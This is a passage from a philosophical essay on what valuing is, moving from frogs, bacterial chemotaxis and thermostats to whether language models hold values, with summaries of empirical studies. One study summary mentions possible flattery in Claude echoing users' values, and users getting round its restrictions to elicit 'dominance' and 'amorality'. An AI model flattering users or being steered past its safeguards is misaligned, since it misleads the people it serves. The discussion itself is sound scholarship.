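4. The snap is a reflex that involves no mental states.
5. So valuing need not involve mental states.

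The first premise defines valuing so broadly that Frankfurt's unwilling addict counts as valuing heroin, since he responds positively to it. Most of the accounts discussed earlier were designed to exclude this case. A defender can answer that the addict values heroin in one respect but not overall. Even so, the argument would show only that the frog has an evaluative attitude, not that it values flies as a cook values good cooking.

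It is also hard to say what makes a response positive. Approaching a thing isn't enough, since a guard dog runs towards a burglar. A positive response needn't preserve its object either, since the frog destroys the fly. The snap is presumably positive because it gets the frog something it needs, but then the frog's needs make it positive, not the three parts.

The third premise is the weakest. The bigot takes Hans's nationality as a reason, whereas a frog will snap at any small, dark, moving thing, even a lead pellet flicked past it. There is a reason for frogs to snap at flies, but that doesn't mean frogs act on it. There is also a reason for a sleeping family to leave a house that is filling with gas, and the family doesn't act on it. A defender of the premise can reply that a snap at a pellet is a mistake, while a ripple on the pond can't be one. That seems right, but it assumes that snapping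 is *for* getting food, and we need to know what makes this true.

The fourth premise depends partly on whether frogs feed by pure reflex. In the 1940s the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry turned frogs' eyes upside down, and the frogs struck downwards at prey above them and never learned to correct their aim. But toads that have been stung while eating a bumblebee refuse bumblebees afterwards, so their feeding isn't pure reflex. Carruthers, who thinks even snails have valence, would probably find something mental in frogs too. Bacteria are a better test of whether valuing needs a mind, because few people think they have one.

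### How a bacterium finds sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium about two micrometres long, swims by rotating several long filaments. When their motors all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and drive the cell forward at 20 to 30 micrometres a second, or at least ten body lengths. Each run lasts about a second. Then one or more motors reverse, the bundle separates, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off again in a largely random direction.

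The cell can't steer towards sugar, but it gets there by tumbling less often when the sugar is increasing. This is chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, and it works like this:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind molecules of an attractant, such as a sugar or an amino acid, sometimes with the help of a carrier protein.
2. The receptors control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. When more attractant binds, the enzyme slows down.
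3. CheY with phosphate attached drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. With less of it about, the cell tumbles less and its runs get longer.
4. Meanwhile, a slower reaction adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. These bring the enzyme back to its usual speed even though the attractant is still there.

The tags therefore depend on how much attractant there was a few seconds ago, while the binding depends on how much there is now. The cell tumbles at its normal rate if the two match, but keeps going if there is more attractant now. In effect, it compares roughly the last second with the three or so seconds before it.

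In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland confirmed that related bacteria compare the concentration of attractant over time, not between their two ends. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a stronger but uniform solution of attractant, so no direction was better than any other. The bacteria still swam smoothly for a while, as if they were getting closer to something, and then went back to tumbling.

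In *Valuation*, a master's thesis at the Central European University in Vienna, Krude (2025) says the bacterium has "knowledge-how". The structure of its body is enough to produce the right movements, so it needs no internal description of where the sugar is.

We can explain the bacterium's behavior without using the word "good". A projectivist can say that its chemistry makes it behave as it does, and that we admire the result and describe it as a search for something desirable.

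### Why sugar might matter to the cell

Enactivists think this leaves out the cell's own stake in what happens. Enactivism is the view that cognition consists in a living thing's activity in its surroundings. Its main defenders include the biologist Francisco Varela and the philosophers Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo. They begin with autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's enzymes and membrane enable the reactions that produce more enzymes and membrane. If those reactions stop, the cell falls apart, so it has to keep taking in material from outside while remaining distinct from its surroundings.

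A sugar molecule has the same structure whether or not any bacteria exist, but it is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. Enactivists infer that the cell brings significance into a world that had none, and they call this sense-making. As Krude reports, Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch wrote that a living system "selects or enacts a domain of significance" from its surroundings.

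The American psychologist James Gibson proposed a theory of affordances, which are what an environment offers an animal for good or ill. Like projectivism, the theory makes value depend on the creature, but in a different way. Gibson rejected pictures like Hume's, in which the mind gilds objects with value. *Affective Affordances* (2016) quotes his denial that we begin with a "value-free physical object to which meaning is somehow added". A ledge affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant, and this is a fact about the ledge and the animal together. Vogelmann (2024) extends the idea to feelings, arguing that when something appears valuable to us, we are perceiving an affordance.

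Projectivists can accept all of these facts. It is a biological fact that sugar nourishes bacteria, and a bacterium swims towards sugar without judging that anyone ought to have it. Projectivists will ask whether nourishing a cell is enough to make the sugar matter *to* it.

Di Paolo saw a difficulty in explaining significance through self-production. A system either goes on producing itself or it doesn't, so self-production alone doesn't make one condition in which the system survives better than another. Similarly, two shopkeepers can both be solvent, though one never looks at her accounts and has been lucky, while the other notices that her balance is falling and cuts her spending. Only the second responds to getting closer to bankruptcy.

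In 2005 Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can register, in some way, that it is moving towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to reverse the trend. On his view, things go better or worse for an organism from its own perspective only if it can do this.

*E. coli* only partly meets this condition. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals it can hardly metabolise and ignores others it metabolises readily, so its receptors don't simply track nourishment. But another receptor, Aer, responds to changes in the cell's energy production. When Aer guides its swimming, the cell is closer to the second shopkeeper, because it is responding to its own state and not just to a chemical that usually improves that state.

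### A thermostat, a misled cell and a thirsty plant

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the boiler. As the room warms, the strip straightens and opens the switch. The thermostat registers a difference between the actual temperature and the set one and acts to reduce it. If a bacterium values sugar, then, we need to explain why a thermostat doesn't value warmth.

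Krude discusses a simpler device, a narrow tube that waters a potted plant. Dry soil draws water from the tube until the soil is too wet to absorb more. The device keeps the soil moist from different starting points and despite disturbances, but these two features aren't enough to give it a goal. A ball in a bowl has no goal, yet it rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released and goes round a finger held in its way. Krude considers the systems theorist Francis Heylighen's suggestion that a system with a goal works towards a state it wouldn't drift into by itself, but an opossum playing dead has a goal and lies as still as the ball. Krude concludes that a system has a goal only if its parts work together to compare how things are with how they should be, and to correct the difference.

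The watering tube probably doesn't pass this test, since its flow just stops when the soil is full, but the thermostat clearly does. This is awkward for Krude, who also holds that wherever there is a goal there is valuation, which would mean that the thermostat values warmth. Krude traces the goals of such devices to the people who install them, as Partridge and Rolston did with the car. That explains where the thermostat's goal came from, but not why having that goal isn't valuing.

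Enactivists can say that a thermostat has nothing at stake, because it will last just as long in a cold room. But a thermostat could be built to draw its power from the room's warmth and to stop for good if the room stayed cold. It would then have to act to keep working. Enactivists would still deny that it has anything at stake because it doesn't produce its own parts, but it isn't obvious why that should matter so much more than keeping its power on.

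The second case is Krude's bacterium with a faulty sensor. Its metabolism can use only sucrose, but its sensor responds only to trehalose, a similar sugar that we assume it can't digest. It swims towards trehalose from any direction and gets round obstacles, but starves because it never pursues sucrose, the sugar that is good for it.

Krude thinks there are two kinds of value here. From a biologist's third-person point of view, only sucrose has value for the cell, and the cell's attraction to trehalose is a malfunction. From the cell's first-person point of view, only trehalose has value, since sucrose makes no difference to anything the cell does. But the only evidence of this point of view is that the cell swims towards trehalose, and the thermostat also "pursues" its set temperature. So by calling the cell's point of view "first-person", Krude seems to assume what needs to be shown.

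The bacterium also creates a problem for enactivists, who hold that sugar has significance for the cell because the cell needs it to keep itself going. If significance depends on that need, trehalose has none for this cell, even though the cell swims towards it. If significance depends instead on what the cell detects and pursues, trehalose is significant, but self-maintenance no longer explains why. An enactivist can answer that self-maintenance gives the cell as a whole something to lose, and that a creature with something to lose can pursue the wrong thing, as a smoker does. This reply is fair and explains what the misled cell has that a thermostat lacks, but it doesn't explain what makes swimming towards trehalose an attitude to it.

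Plants can also benefit from things without responding to them. A plant benefits from water and from dissolved minerals that it may have no means of detecting. When the soil dries out, the plant produces a hormone that closes the pores in its leaves, which saves water but also keeps out the carbon dioxide it needs to grow. Closing the pores is a response to a shortage, but water from a gardener would benefit the plant even if it had no such response.

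In all three cases, critics can object that showing what is good for a thing and what it does doesn't show that it values anything. Rolston thought a plant's use of what benefits it was already a kind of valuing. The case of the misled cell shows that benefit isn't enough for valuing, because sucrose benefits the cell but the cell has no attitude of any kind to sucrose. If cells and plants value anything, they must do so through their responses.

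### Standards that come from evolution

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan offers a way to call some responses mistakes without mentioning minds or designers. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist today. Likewise, frogs snap because snapping brought their ancestors food. A snap at a pellet therefore fails to do what snaps are for, and the misled bacterium's sensor is defective however reliably it detects trehalose.

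This supplies the standard the frog argument was missing, but such a standard may not be the creature's own. During mating, a male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs, and she often eats him. Biologists think the somersault evolved because males who get eaten mate for longer and father more young. The somersault has a function, but fulfilling that function does the spider himself no good. Kidneys also have functions and can fail to perform them, but few people would say a kidney values clean blood.

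Enactivists also object to making an organism's norms depend entirely on its evolutionary past. A bacterium that formed by chance, molecule for molecule like an ordinary one, would have no evolved functions, but it would need sugar just as much. Sepúlveda–Pedro (2021) complains that philosophers who concentrate on natural selection neglect the enactive claim that each organism sets its own norms for dealing with its environment, partly through its development. The enactive view has the advantage of explaining why the norm belongs to this organism, but Millikan can more easily explain why chasing trehalose breaks it.

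Millikan's other idea, that the simplest representations describe and direct at once, brings evolved functions closer to valuing. She calls these "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after Dr Dolittle's animal with a head at each end. The frog's representation would mean something like "food there" and "snap" together. According to *Valent Representation* (Hatzimoysis 2024), Millikan took these to be more primitive than pure descriptions or pure goals, because it takes a more advanced creature to store information it has no immediate use for, or to represent a goal it doesn't yet know how to reach.

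### Cochrane's control loop

The philosopher Tom Cochrane builds on this idea in a blog post, *2. Valent Representation*, which summarises the central proposal of his book *The Emotional Mind* (2018). He calls a representation "valent" if it represents its object in a positive or negative way, and he explains this by what the representation triggers. In his example, heat activates a detector in a creature, which makes the creature move back. This reduces the heat that reaches the detector, and the detector stops responding. In an attractant loop, by contrast, a shortage of food triggers a response that secures some.

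He requires five things:

1. The system is a living creature.
2. There is a type of object or property for it to represent.
3. A sign of that object raises or lowers activity in a detector inside the creature.
4. The detector's activity triggers a specific response that is physically distinct from it.
5. The response can reduce the object's power to go on triggering it.

The fourth condition excludes the watering tube, which has no separate detector. The thermostat meets every condition except the first. Cold activates the strip, the strip turns on the boiler, and the boiler removes the cold. The misled bacterium meets all five, since a fall in trehalose makes it tumble, and tumbling can put it on a course where trehalose rises again. On this model, the bacterium represents trehalose positively even though trehalose does it no good.

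So being alive must be what separates the bacterium from the thermostat. Cochrane argues for this in much of his first chapter, where he discusses what it takes to be alive and why some feedback loops represent and others don't. But a critic will want to know what a living loop does differently that makes it evaluate, while a metal one only regulates. Cochrane also thinks that pain, pleasure and emotion need more elaborate structures, though they all reduce to the same basic loop.

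Hatzimoysis finds several simple organisms that fit the model. When herbivores attack a wild lima bean, its leaves release an airborne chemical that makes nearby leaves secrete sugar, which attracts ants that drive the attackers off. A small burrowing clam digs deeper when it detects traces of crabs feeding on other clams, and comes back up when the traces fade. Some bacteria respond to damage to their outer layers by firing toxins in the direction of the attack.

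He doubts that the model extends much further. Drawing on work by Mark Bauer, he reports that several animals, including paper wasps, canyon wrens and prairie dogs, may check whether a signal is true, or accept its information without doing what it directs. They couldn't do this if description and direction were a single state. He concludes that emotions are unlikely to be elaborations of Cochrane's loop.

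The same evidence bears on the frog argument, whose second premise required a cognitive part, a non-cognitive part and a reason to link them. In the bean and the bacterium, the two parts are one state that we describe in two ways, so there is nothing for a reason to link. But a well-fed wren may register a berry without wanting it, so it makes more sense to say that the wren's wanting is a response to its registering.

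The accounts discussed so far disagree about the three cases:

| What is enough for valuing | Thermostat and warmth | Misled cell and trehalose | Plant and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation towards a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, when it responds to dryness |
| Cochrane's loop | No, because it isn't alive | Yes | Yes, when it responds to dryness |
| Adaptive self-maintenance | No | Disputed | Yes, when it responds to dryness |
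| A response doing what it evolved to do | No, its function comes from its makers | No, the sensor is faulty | Yes, when it responds to dryness |

Cochrane offers his loop as an account of representation, and Millikan offers her theory as an account of function and content. The table shows what would follow if someone used them to define valuing instead.

### What would separate valuing from regulation

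Krude's own account is also graded and follows the philosopher Kim Sterelny's work on the evolution of cognition. At the first stage, a single cue triggers a fixed response. A cockroach, for example, runs from a puff of air, and this response works despite many false alarms because running needlessly is far less harmful than being eaten. At the second stage, the same cue can lead to different responses. At the third, which Sterelny thinks even great apes may not fully reach, representations are no longer tied to particular responses and can become goals in their own right, as when a hunger striker starves for the sake of justice.

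Krude counts all three stages as valuation but admits that a creature at the first stage can't value its responses, because it has only one response to each cue. Someone who wants to distinguish valuing from regulating could look at what the later stages add.

Learning is one candidate. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, argues that evaluating things as better or worse is fundamental to what minds do. She relies on reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can improve its behaviour by trial and error. There, "reward" is how desirable a state is in itself, and "value" is how much reward the agent can expect to follow from it. For example, drinking coffee is rewarding, and grinding the beans has value, though no reward of its own, because it leads to the coffee. The agent corrects these values from experience, as the reward system does in Pober's argument.

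The bacterium's methyl tags also record the past and change with experience, but they only reset the level against which the cell measures the next change. They never alter which chemicals attract it. If the misled cell could learn, each failure to get energy from trehalose would make trehalose less attractive. The sea slug *Aplysia* can learn in a similar way. As Krude explains, when a reward follows one of its movements, the connections between its neurons change and it repeats the movement more regularly.

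Trade-offs are less useful for drawing the line, because bacteria, like crabs and bees, weigh harms against benefits, though in a modest way. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent together, and found that the bacteria moved towards or away from them depending on which was present at the more effective concentration. All the receptors act on the same messenger protein, so the cell needs nothing extra to combine their signals. Krude's example of a zebra at a waterhole involves a more demanding trade-off, because the weight of each consideration changes with the animal's needs. If the zebra sees a crocodile, it may flee or drink anyway, depending on how thirsty it is and how far it has walked.

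The third candidate is the possibility of error by the system's own standard. A thermostat with a failed sensor goes wrong by the standard of whoever wants the room warm. The misled bacterium that starves among trehalose goes wrong by the standards of its ancestry and its survival, but nothing in the cell registers that what it was doing has failed. By contrast, a toad that takes a bumblebee for food and gets stung treats bumblebees differently afterwards. This later behaviour shows that the bee fell short of the toad's own standard, so no observer has to supply one.

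It is reasonable to say that evaluative attitudes have clearly begun in a toad that pursues something, is stung, and turns against what it pursued. This doesn't require reflection, and may not require feeling. Someone who thinks valuing must involve felt experience will exclude any toad that doesn't feel the sting. Someone who finds valuing in every feedback loop in a living thing will reply that the toad only does more flexibly what the bacterium already did, and no experiment could show that they are misusing the word "valuing".

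Learning also leaves part of the standard unchanged. The toad can learn that bumblebees are bad to eat, but it didn't learn to mind being stung. Haas points out that rewards in nature don't come already assigned, as points do in a video game, so an animal has to assign them itself, and researchers disagree about how. Evolution presumably determined most of the toad's rewards. If the toad's standard is still its own, then a standard can belong to a creature that didn't choose it and could never question it.

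## Whose values an artificial system can be said to hold

A toad that has been stung shows its aversion to bumblebees by refusing to eat them, but our evidence for any values a language model holds is mostly the sentences it produces. Developers train this kind of program on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, and then usually train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Suppose a man asks one for a joke about a colleague's stammer, and it declines, replying that mocking a stammer is cruel and that cruelty is wrong. We would take this reply to express disapproval if a person had written it, but when a program produces it, we have to ask whose disapproval it expresses, if anyone's.

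### Six candidates

| Whose value it might be | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The authors of the training text | They were against cruelty, and the reply passes on their attitude |
| The people who trained the model | They wanted it to refuse such jokes, and it refuses because they trained it to |
| The character the model presents | Being against cruelty is part of the character |
| The user | The disapproval exists only in his reading of the reply |
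| The system itself | Something in it amounts to being against cruelty and helps to produce the refusal |
| No one | No attitude lies behind the reply |

Many of the people who wrote the training text hated cruelty, but others wrote cruel jokes, and the model learned from both. An anthology of sayings against cruelty can pass on its writers' attitude because an editor chose the sayings. The attitudes of the people who wrote the training text can't alone explain why the model refuses to write a cruel joke when it could have written one.

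The people who trained it are more like the editor. The refusal may express their policy, just as a "No smoking" sign expresses a restaurant owner's policy although the sign has no view about smoking. The refusal needn't express the developers' disapproval of cruelty, since they may only want to avoid bad publicity. And when a model behaves in ways they tried to prevent, its behavior can't express their policy.

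It can be true in a novel that an aunt hates cruelty, even though she doesn't exist. The character a model plays may be against cruelty in this sense, and the same model might play a bully just as convincingly if someone asked it to. A fictional attitude needs only a fictional valuer, so the character's attitude leaves open whether anything real is against cruelty.

The user who wanted the joke is unlike the miserable person who finds the weather miserable. He doesn't disapprove of the joke, so he isn't projecting his own attitude onto the model. He is attributing to it the attitude he would expect from a person who wrote the same reply. That may explain why the reply sounds disapproving to him, but it doesn't explain why the model refused.

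A value that an artificial system expresses could belong to both the system and its developers. A child who learned contempt for the neighbours from her parents feels contempt herself, so the system may hold the value even if its developers gave it the response. But if the system has no attitude and the developers don't care either, the response may not express anyone's values, like the cry of a parrot that has learned to shout "Shame!"

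### Producing the sentence and having the attitude

If a model replies that cruelty is wrong, a realist can call the reply true, just as an almanac's entry for high tide is true if it gives the right time, although the almanac believes nothing. An expressivist can also call the reply true, because that is a way of agreeing with it. But he explains what "cruelty is wrong" means by the attitude people express with it, and the model may have no such attitude. Perhaps the words keep their usual meaning anyway, as "We apologise for the delay" does in a recorded announcement even if nobody at the station is sorry.

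It is harder for an expressivist to say that the model *judges* cruelty to be wrong. A realist may think that a suitable belief is enough, and a system trained on text might acquire beliefs. An expressivist like Blackburn thinks that no belief about how things are is enough. An anthropologist can learn to predict exactly which foods islanders will call taboo and still eat all of them herself. A model that predicted exactly what people would call cruel might likewise know everything about our disapproval without sharing it. The model might also reason correctly from a conditional that begins "if lying is wrong", but, as the Frege–Geach problem showed, a person can accept such a conditional without disapproving of lying.

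Blackburn's comparison of an ethical agent to a device can make this gap look smaller than it is. The device takes in a description of a situation and produces an attitude. A language model also takes in a description, but it produces text.

Mogensen points out that noncognitivists don't have to identify value judgments with emotions, so the gap need not be a lack of feeling. On Gibbard's account, accepting a norm requires, roughly, a motivational tendency to follow it and a disposition to avow it sincerely in discussion. The model refuses cruel jokes and states the norm against them, but we don't know whether it is motivated to follow the norm or sincere in stating it.

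Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, makes the idea of sincerity more definite. He distinguishes asserting a thought from merely "venting" what is present in one's experience or training data. To assert something is to take on a commitment, and he lists six abilities that this involves:

1. Guiding oneself by the norms of a practice.
2. Forming commitments about what is so.
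3. Keeping them over time.
4. Noticing when they conflict with each other or with new evidence.
5. Revising them, and being motivated to, when they turn out to be mistaken.
6. Explaining all this to others who ask.

Rousse's list is about beliefs, but we can apply it to values. Suppose the man adds that his colleague performs comedy about his own stammer and has asked for material, and the model then writes the joke. A person might do the same because she now sees that the joke would humiliate nobody. We could test whether the model's response depends on this reason by running the conversation again and having the man just repeat his request more angrily. If the model writes the joke just as readily, it has probably just shifted in response to new input. Rousse thinks the important question about language models is whether they respond to reasons or just shift with new input, since they already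 adjust their output to the conversation in very sophisticated ways.

His conditions are demanding. He says that a cat that has learned to expect food when it hears a tin opener doesn't meet them, because it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence of food. So a model could meet none of them and still have the simpler evaluative attitudes that animals may have.

### Emotion and relevance

In *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, Seager gives projection a practical function, which he explains through an old problem in artificial intelligence. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty for programs that reason by formal logic. A program dialling a telephone number needs a premise stating that dialling won't change the number, and countless others of this kind. Researchers eventually dealt with this by having programs assume that things stay the same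 unless something acts on them. But the wider problem of how to tell what is relevant remained. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa described it as a paradox in which we seem to need to examine everything to know what we can ignore.

De Sousa's solution was that emotions make a few things stand out before we start to reason. A pilot who sees a red light on the instrument panel may be terrified at once and attend to nothing else, though nobody is born afraid of red lights. Seager adds that the light *looks* threatening to the pilot. He calls such apparent features "axiological properties", and includes attractiveness, beauty and fairness among them. He thinks they are projected, and that the physical world contains nothing quite like them, just as some philosophers think it contains nothing quite like the colours we see.

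On Seager's view, projected properties such as danger are still a good guide to the world, because they depend on Gibson's affordances, meaning what surroundings offer a creature. Creatures that projected danger onto the wrong things tended to die. Unlike Hume, Seager holds that the mind represents objects as having properties that were never mental. These representations are useful even though nothing has the properties.

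On this theory, Jane's disapproval helps to explain why she notices the cat's howls and not the colour of the fence, as well as being a verdict she reaches after collecting the facts. Seager thinks the theory also explains our failures. One of his examples is a man who was filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour and lit a cigarette lighter to see how full it was. The inference he missed was easy, but apparently the danger didn't occur to him.

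A machine without emotions would have to find what is relevant in some other way. Seager's evidence that machines are bad at this is out of date. He cites GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which answered "Queen Elizabeth" when asked who was president of the United States in 1600. Later models seldom make mistakes like this, and the model in our example picks out the stammer as what matters about the request. Perhaps emotion isn't needed to find what is relevant, or perhaps the model relies indirectly on human emotions, because it learned from what people wrote and people tend to write about what strikes them as important.

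If a model relies on our values, it may identify what matters to people even though nothing matters to it. Seager says that a creature's nature partly determines what its surroundings offer it. A cruel joke can hurt one person and amuse another, but it is hard to see what good or harm the joke offers the model. An enactivist would add that the model doesn't have to keep itself alive.

### Could a system without feelings have values of its own?

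Mogensen imagines an agent called Artemis, who may be a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate and coherent value judgments, understands her situation and acts on her judgments. She also has the right kind of history, which might mean, for example, that nobody has bypassed her control over her own mind and given her values she can't get rid of. But she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. Mogensen argues that Artemis is autonomous, because these conditions are enough for autonomy and none of them requires feelings.

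Some philosophers hold that emotions are value judgments, in which case Artemis would have emotions after all. Mogensen replies that even they don't count every value judgment as an emotion. They mean judgments about particular subjects, such as things that are important to us and beyond our control, or judgments made in a particular way, such as hastily and dogmatically. Artemis can think cruelty is wrong without thinking it in that way.

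He doubts that anything could be good or bad *for* Artemis, because she has no feelings about anything. Even so, he thinks we could wrong her. It would be wrong to kill any number of agents like her in order to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry, and he thinks their autonomy best explains why.

Whether Artemis values kindness depends on which account of valuing we accept. She does on Watson's early view, since she judges kindness worth pursuing, but not on Scheffler's, since she has no emotions about it. So a machine's judgment that cruelty is wrong could be fully its own even if the machine didn't value kindness in the way most people do.

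Mogensen's condition about history is difficult to apply to a language model. Developers shaped the model's responses without its agreement, which seems to make its values theirs. But before training, the model had no capacity for self-control that they could bypass, and parents also shape a small child before she can agree to anything. The objection is stronger if developers retrain a system that can already reflect on its values. Mogensen claims only that his conditions are sufficient for autonomy, so a system that fails this one might still be autonomous.

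### Values in real conversations

In research on the values that language models express, "having a value" can mean several things. A value is stable if it appears on different occasions and in different wordings, coherent if it fits with the model's other values, and resistant if it survives attempts to change it. Concern involves more than these three properties, because someone who refuses to tell a joke out of concern for a colleague minds what happens to that colleague.

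Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied conversations between the public and Claude, a chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on more than facts. To protect users' privacy, they had other Claude models read the conversations and list the values in them. They defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to influence a reply, and made no claim about what underlay it.

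They found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These appeared across many kinds of task, which is some evidence of stability. Most of the others depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. This variation doesn't necessarily count against stability, since a person with constant values also mentions different ones at a funeral and at a job interview.

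Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when people wanted harmful or unethical material. Our refused joke is an example of this resistance. But resisting a request doesn't show that a model's values resist change. Huang and colleagues didn't try to change Claude's values, or test whether they were coherent or whether any concern lay behind them.

Huang and colleagues' results bear on whose values Claude expresses. The common values fit the developers' stated aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A few conversations contained values the developers didn't want, such as "dominance" and "amorality", which Huang and colleagues suspect came from users getting round the model's restrictions. Users also seem to have influenced Claude in more ordinary ways. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in 20.1%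 of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is suitable responsiveness or flattery. They also warn that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness when it reads its own conversations.

### Do the values survive a change of wording?

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 large language models (LLMs) on 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, politics and other topics. They put each question in 625 invented situations, combining different levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They used the answers to score each model on ten kinds of value, such as power, tradition and benevolence, and compared the scores with those of about 95,000 people.

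The models resembled one another much more than people do. Most models differed more from the most similar country than any two countries differed from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs have values, meaning a latent and stable structure of preferences. The clustering partly supports this, but the scores also changed with the situation. Descriptions of social norms significantly affected scores for eight of the ten kinds of value. Scores for benevolence and universalism, the values closest to our model's opposition to cruelty, changed little.

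Zhang and colleagues also describe a "swing" in models' answers when the question stays the same. They asked two models five times to choose an emoji for each tweet, and the answers were inconsistent on more than half of the tweets. This is weak evidence about values, because choosing an emoji involves interpretation but hardly shows what a model is for or against.

Their evidence on resistance to change is more relevant. They took two small models and tried to shift each of the ten scores with prompts, step-by-step reasoning and further training. One prompt raised a model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85. On another dataset, a prompt alone produced the required shift in 17 of the 20 cases, including benevolence in both models. These values were not very resistant, although those of larger models might be more so.

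A woman told to fill in a questionnaire as a tyrant would also give tyrannical answers, but her own values wouldn't change. Perhaps a prompt likewise changes only the character that the model presents. But the woman returns to her own values when she stops pretending. Without the prompt, the model returns to the character its developers trained it to present, and we still don't know whether that character's values are the system's own.

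Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that language models have coherent preferences. Preferences are coherent if they fit into a single ranking, so that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. A model whose answers vary could still meet this standard, because its average answers may form a coherent ranking. But results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ranking might change with the situation described, in which case it is unclear which ranking is the model's. Even a stable, coherent ranking wouldn't show that a model cares about what it ranks, since a price list also ranks items coherently without caring about any of them.

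### Writing a case and judging it

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VALCON*, tested whether models apply a principle in the same way when they write and when they judge. They gave 24 models 158 principles, on subjects such as physical safety and national harmony. For each principle, a model wrote about 100 short exchanges, some meant to comply with it and some to violate it. The same model, without access to the earlier instructions, then judged whether each exchange complied. Its judgments matched the instructions in 71% to 99.8% of cases, with one version of Qwen the lowest and GPT-5.1 the highest.

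The low scores seem to reflect failures in writing more than hypocrisy. Wu and colleagues examined 200 of the disagreements and found that in 82% the model had failed to write the kind of exchange it was asked for, then judged the result correctly. Only 15% were reversals by the judge. Another Qwen model's self-agreement was 93% overall, but only 68% when compliant and violating cases counted equally, apparently because it avoided writing violations. A model could therefore score lower because it is reluctant to write something cruel, even as an example.

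This is evidence about coherence between two roles. It doesn't show that the models hold the principles, because Wu and colleagues supplied the principles. A magistrate can consistently apply a law while thinking it a bad one. The agreement scores also don't measure whether a model would keep to a principle under pressure, or whether it cares about the people the principle protects.

### Moral goodness and good grammar

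Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked whether models distinguish between different kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine, and made versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People's moral ratings of these sentences were almost unrelated to their grammar ratings (correlation 0.05).

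In several models the correlation was much higher, for example 0.46 in one version of Qwen and 0.40 in one of Gemma. On a scale from −10 to 10, the Qwen model rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of one about paying for clean water in poor villages at 9.29. Grammar, however, hardly affected the models' moral ratings, which closely matched people's. The closed models that Cho and colleagues tested largely avoided confusing morality with grammar, but some confused it with price. When the sentences mentioned a watch or a clock in the background, GPT-5.4 nano tended to give a higher economic value if the action was good.

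Cho and colleagues also looked inside some of the models and found a pattern of activity that distinguished good actions from bad ones. They report that interfering with it removed the confusion. So some models have an internal state that represents moral goodness and affects their output. This is the best evidence here for treating the system itself as a candidate for holding the values, because it concerns more than the wording of replies. But representing an action as bad isn't the same as being against it, as the example of the nurse reading a patient's chart showed. The experiment bears on coherence, in the sense of keeping kinds of value distinct, but doesn't test whether the models' moral ratings would resist an attempt to change them.

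The low mark for grammar could reflect strong feeling, as if the model were too appalled by the parent to notice that the sentence was correct. A more mundane explanation is that English uses "good" for both deeds and sentences, and the model hasn't fully separated the two uses. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

### What concern for the colleague would look like

None of these researchers tested concern, and refusing a joke is poor evidence of it, because as far as we can tell the model loses nothing by refusing. The hermit crabs gave up a good shell to escape a shock. In a comparable test, protecting the colleague would mean losing something the model otherwise pursues. Even then, developers could have trained the model to make that sacrifice.

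A better test might be whether the model protects the colleague where no rule about jokes applies. Suppose the man later asks it to plan a meeting at which everybody has to read a page aloud without warning. Someone who cared what happened to the colleague would probably see the problem and suggest sending out the pages beforehand. If the model had the earlier conversation available and planned the meeting without comment, its refusal of the joke would look more like obedience to its developers' rule. If it did suggest a change, and kept noticing such problems in situations its developers hadn't foreseen, the rule would explain less of its behavior. The model might still only be playing the part of a kind assistant, and we would need to know what real concern requires beyond playing that part so thoroughly.
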